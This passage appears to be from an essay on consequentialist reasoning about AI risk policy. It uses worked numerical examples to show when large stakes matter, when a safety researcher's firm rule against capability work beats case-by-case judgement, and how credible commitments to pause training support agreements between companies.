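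One participant in the 2023 exchange thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". The first risk amounts to 48 million deaths on average and the second to 1.2 billion, so a policy that removed the whole risk but caused 10 million deaths would be worth it in both cases. If the policy caused 200 million deaths, it would be worth it only in the second. The participant was therefore right about policies that would cause relatively few deaths. His view sounds like quantity insensitivity, but it would be so only if he said the same about policies that would cause very many.

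Large stakes also don't help anyone choose between two ways of reducing the same risk, because the number of lives at stake multiplies the benefit of both equally. If a year of slowdown would cut the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points and the best technical programme would cut it by 3, the technical programme would save more lives whether the population is 8 billion or 8 trillion. If the figures were reversed, the slowdown would save more. The size of the catastrophe is therefore not a consequentialist reason to avoid comparing the two approaches.

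### Why a consequentialist might refuse to calculate

A rule without exceptions sometimes produces better results than case-by-case judgement, which gives a consequentialist a reason to keep it. This qualifies the defence so far, in which firm refusal is a fault that consequentialist habits correct.

Imagine a safety researcher who has decided never to work on making models more powerful. Now and then a colleague proposes an exception, such as a small improvement that would help her study deception. In this invented example, exceptions are good in 10% of cases. Her judgement is decent but imperfect, so she would accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A good exception gains 5 units and a bad one costs 5. If she judges each case separately, the average result per case is

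0.1 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5

If she always refuses, the result is 0, so the rule is better. Bad proposals outnumber good ones nine to one, so although she isn't a poor judge, even a modest error rate lets through more bad ones than good.

If half of the exceptions are good, judging each case gives

0.5 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5

Now she loses 1.5 units per case by following the rule. With this error rate, the two policies do equally well when 20% of exceptions are good.

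Self-interest strengthens the case for the rule. If the researcher owns shares in the company, she may find reasons to accept half of the bad exceptions instead of a fifth. If 10% of exceptions are good, this raises her average loss from 0.5 to 1.85. She can't correct for this just by thinking harder, because each exception will seem justified at the time. The same is true of a campaigner who has decided never to exaggerate the evidence but whose donors respond best to frightening claims.

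Firm rules also help other people trust a promise. Suppose a company says it will stop training if its rivals do, but everyone knows it will reconsider when the time comes and has a 20% chance of finding an excuse to continue. A rival that needs to be 90% sure won't stop, so both lose the agreement, even though the company would have kept its word four times out of five. A company that followed Irving's plan, pausing first and resuming if nobody joined, would likewise need to state its conditions in advance and stick to them.

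Baron (1994) suggests in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* that people learn rules that produce good results in a limited set of cases, then apply them more widely and forget what they were for. Some people, for example, resist coercive reforms that they judge to be beneficial. A general distrust of coercion may serve them well most of the time, but someone who thinks an AI treaty would save millions of lives and opposes it only because it is coercive may have carried the rule too far. An advocate of a slowdown may have made the same mistake if they first refused to help AI companies when the companies had no serious safety teams, and still refuse without asking whether anything has changed.

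Baron's account can help distinguish a rule that someone keeps for its results from a protected value. Both lead to the same refusal in any single case, so asking about the rule is more useful than asking about the case. The researcher in the example should be able to say roughly what share of exceptions she thinks are good, and should give up the rule if she learns that the share is well above 20%. If no share would change her mind, she isn't keeping the rule for its results.

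She should also consider how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a bad exception does 100 units of harm and a good one still gains only 5, she should keep the rule unless more than 83% of exceptions are good. Many advocates of a slowdown see building superintelligence this way, because they expect a wrong decision to build to be far worse than a wrong decision to refuse. Someone who thinks refusing would let a careless rival build it first sees a possible catastrophe either way. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls back to 20%, however large the stakes.
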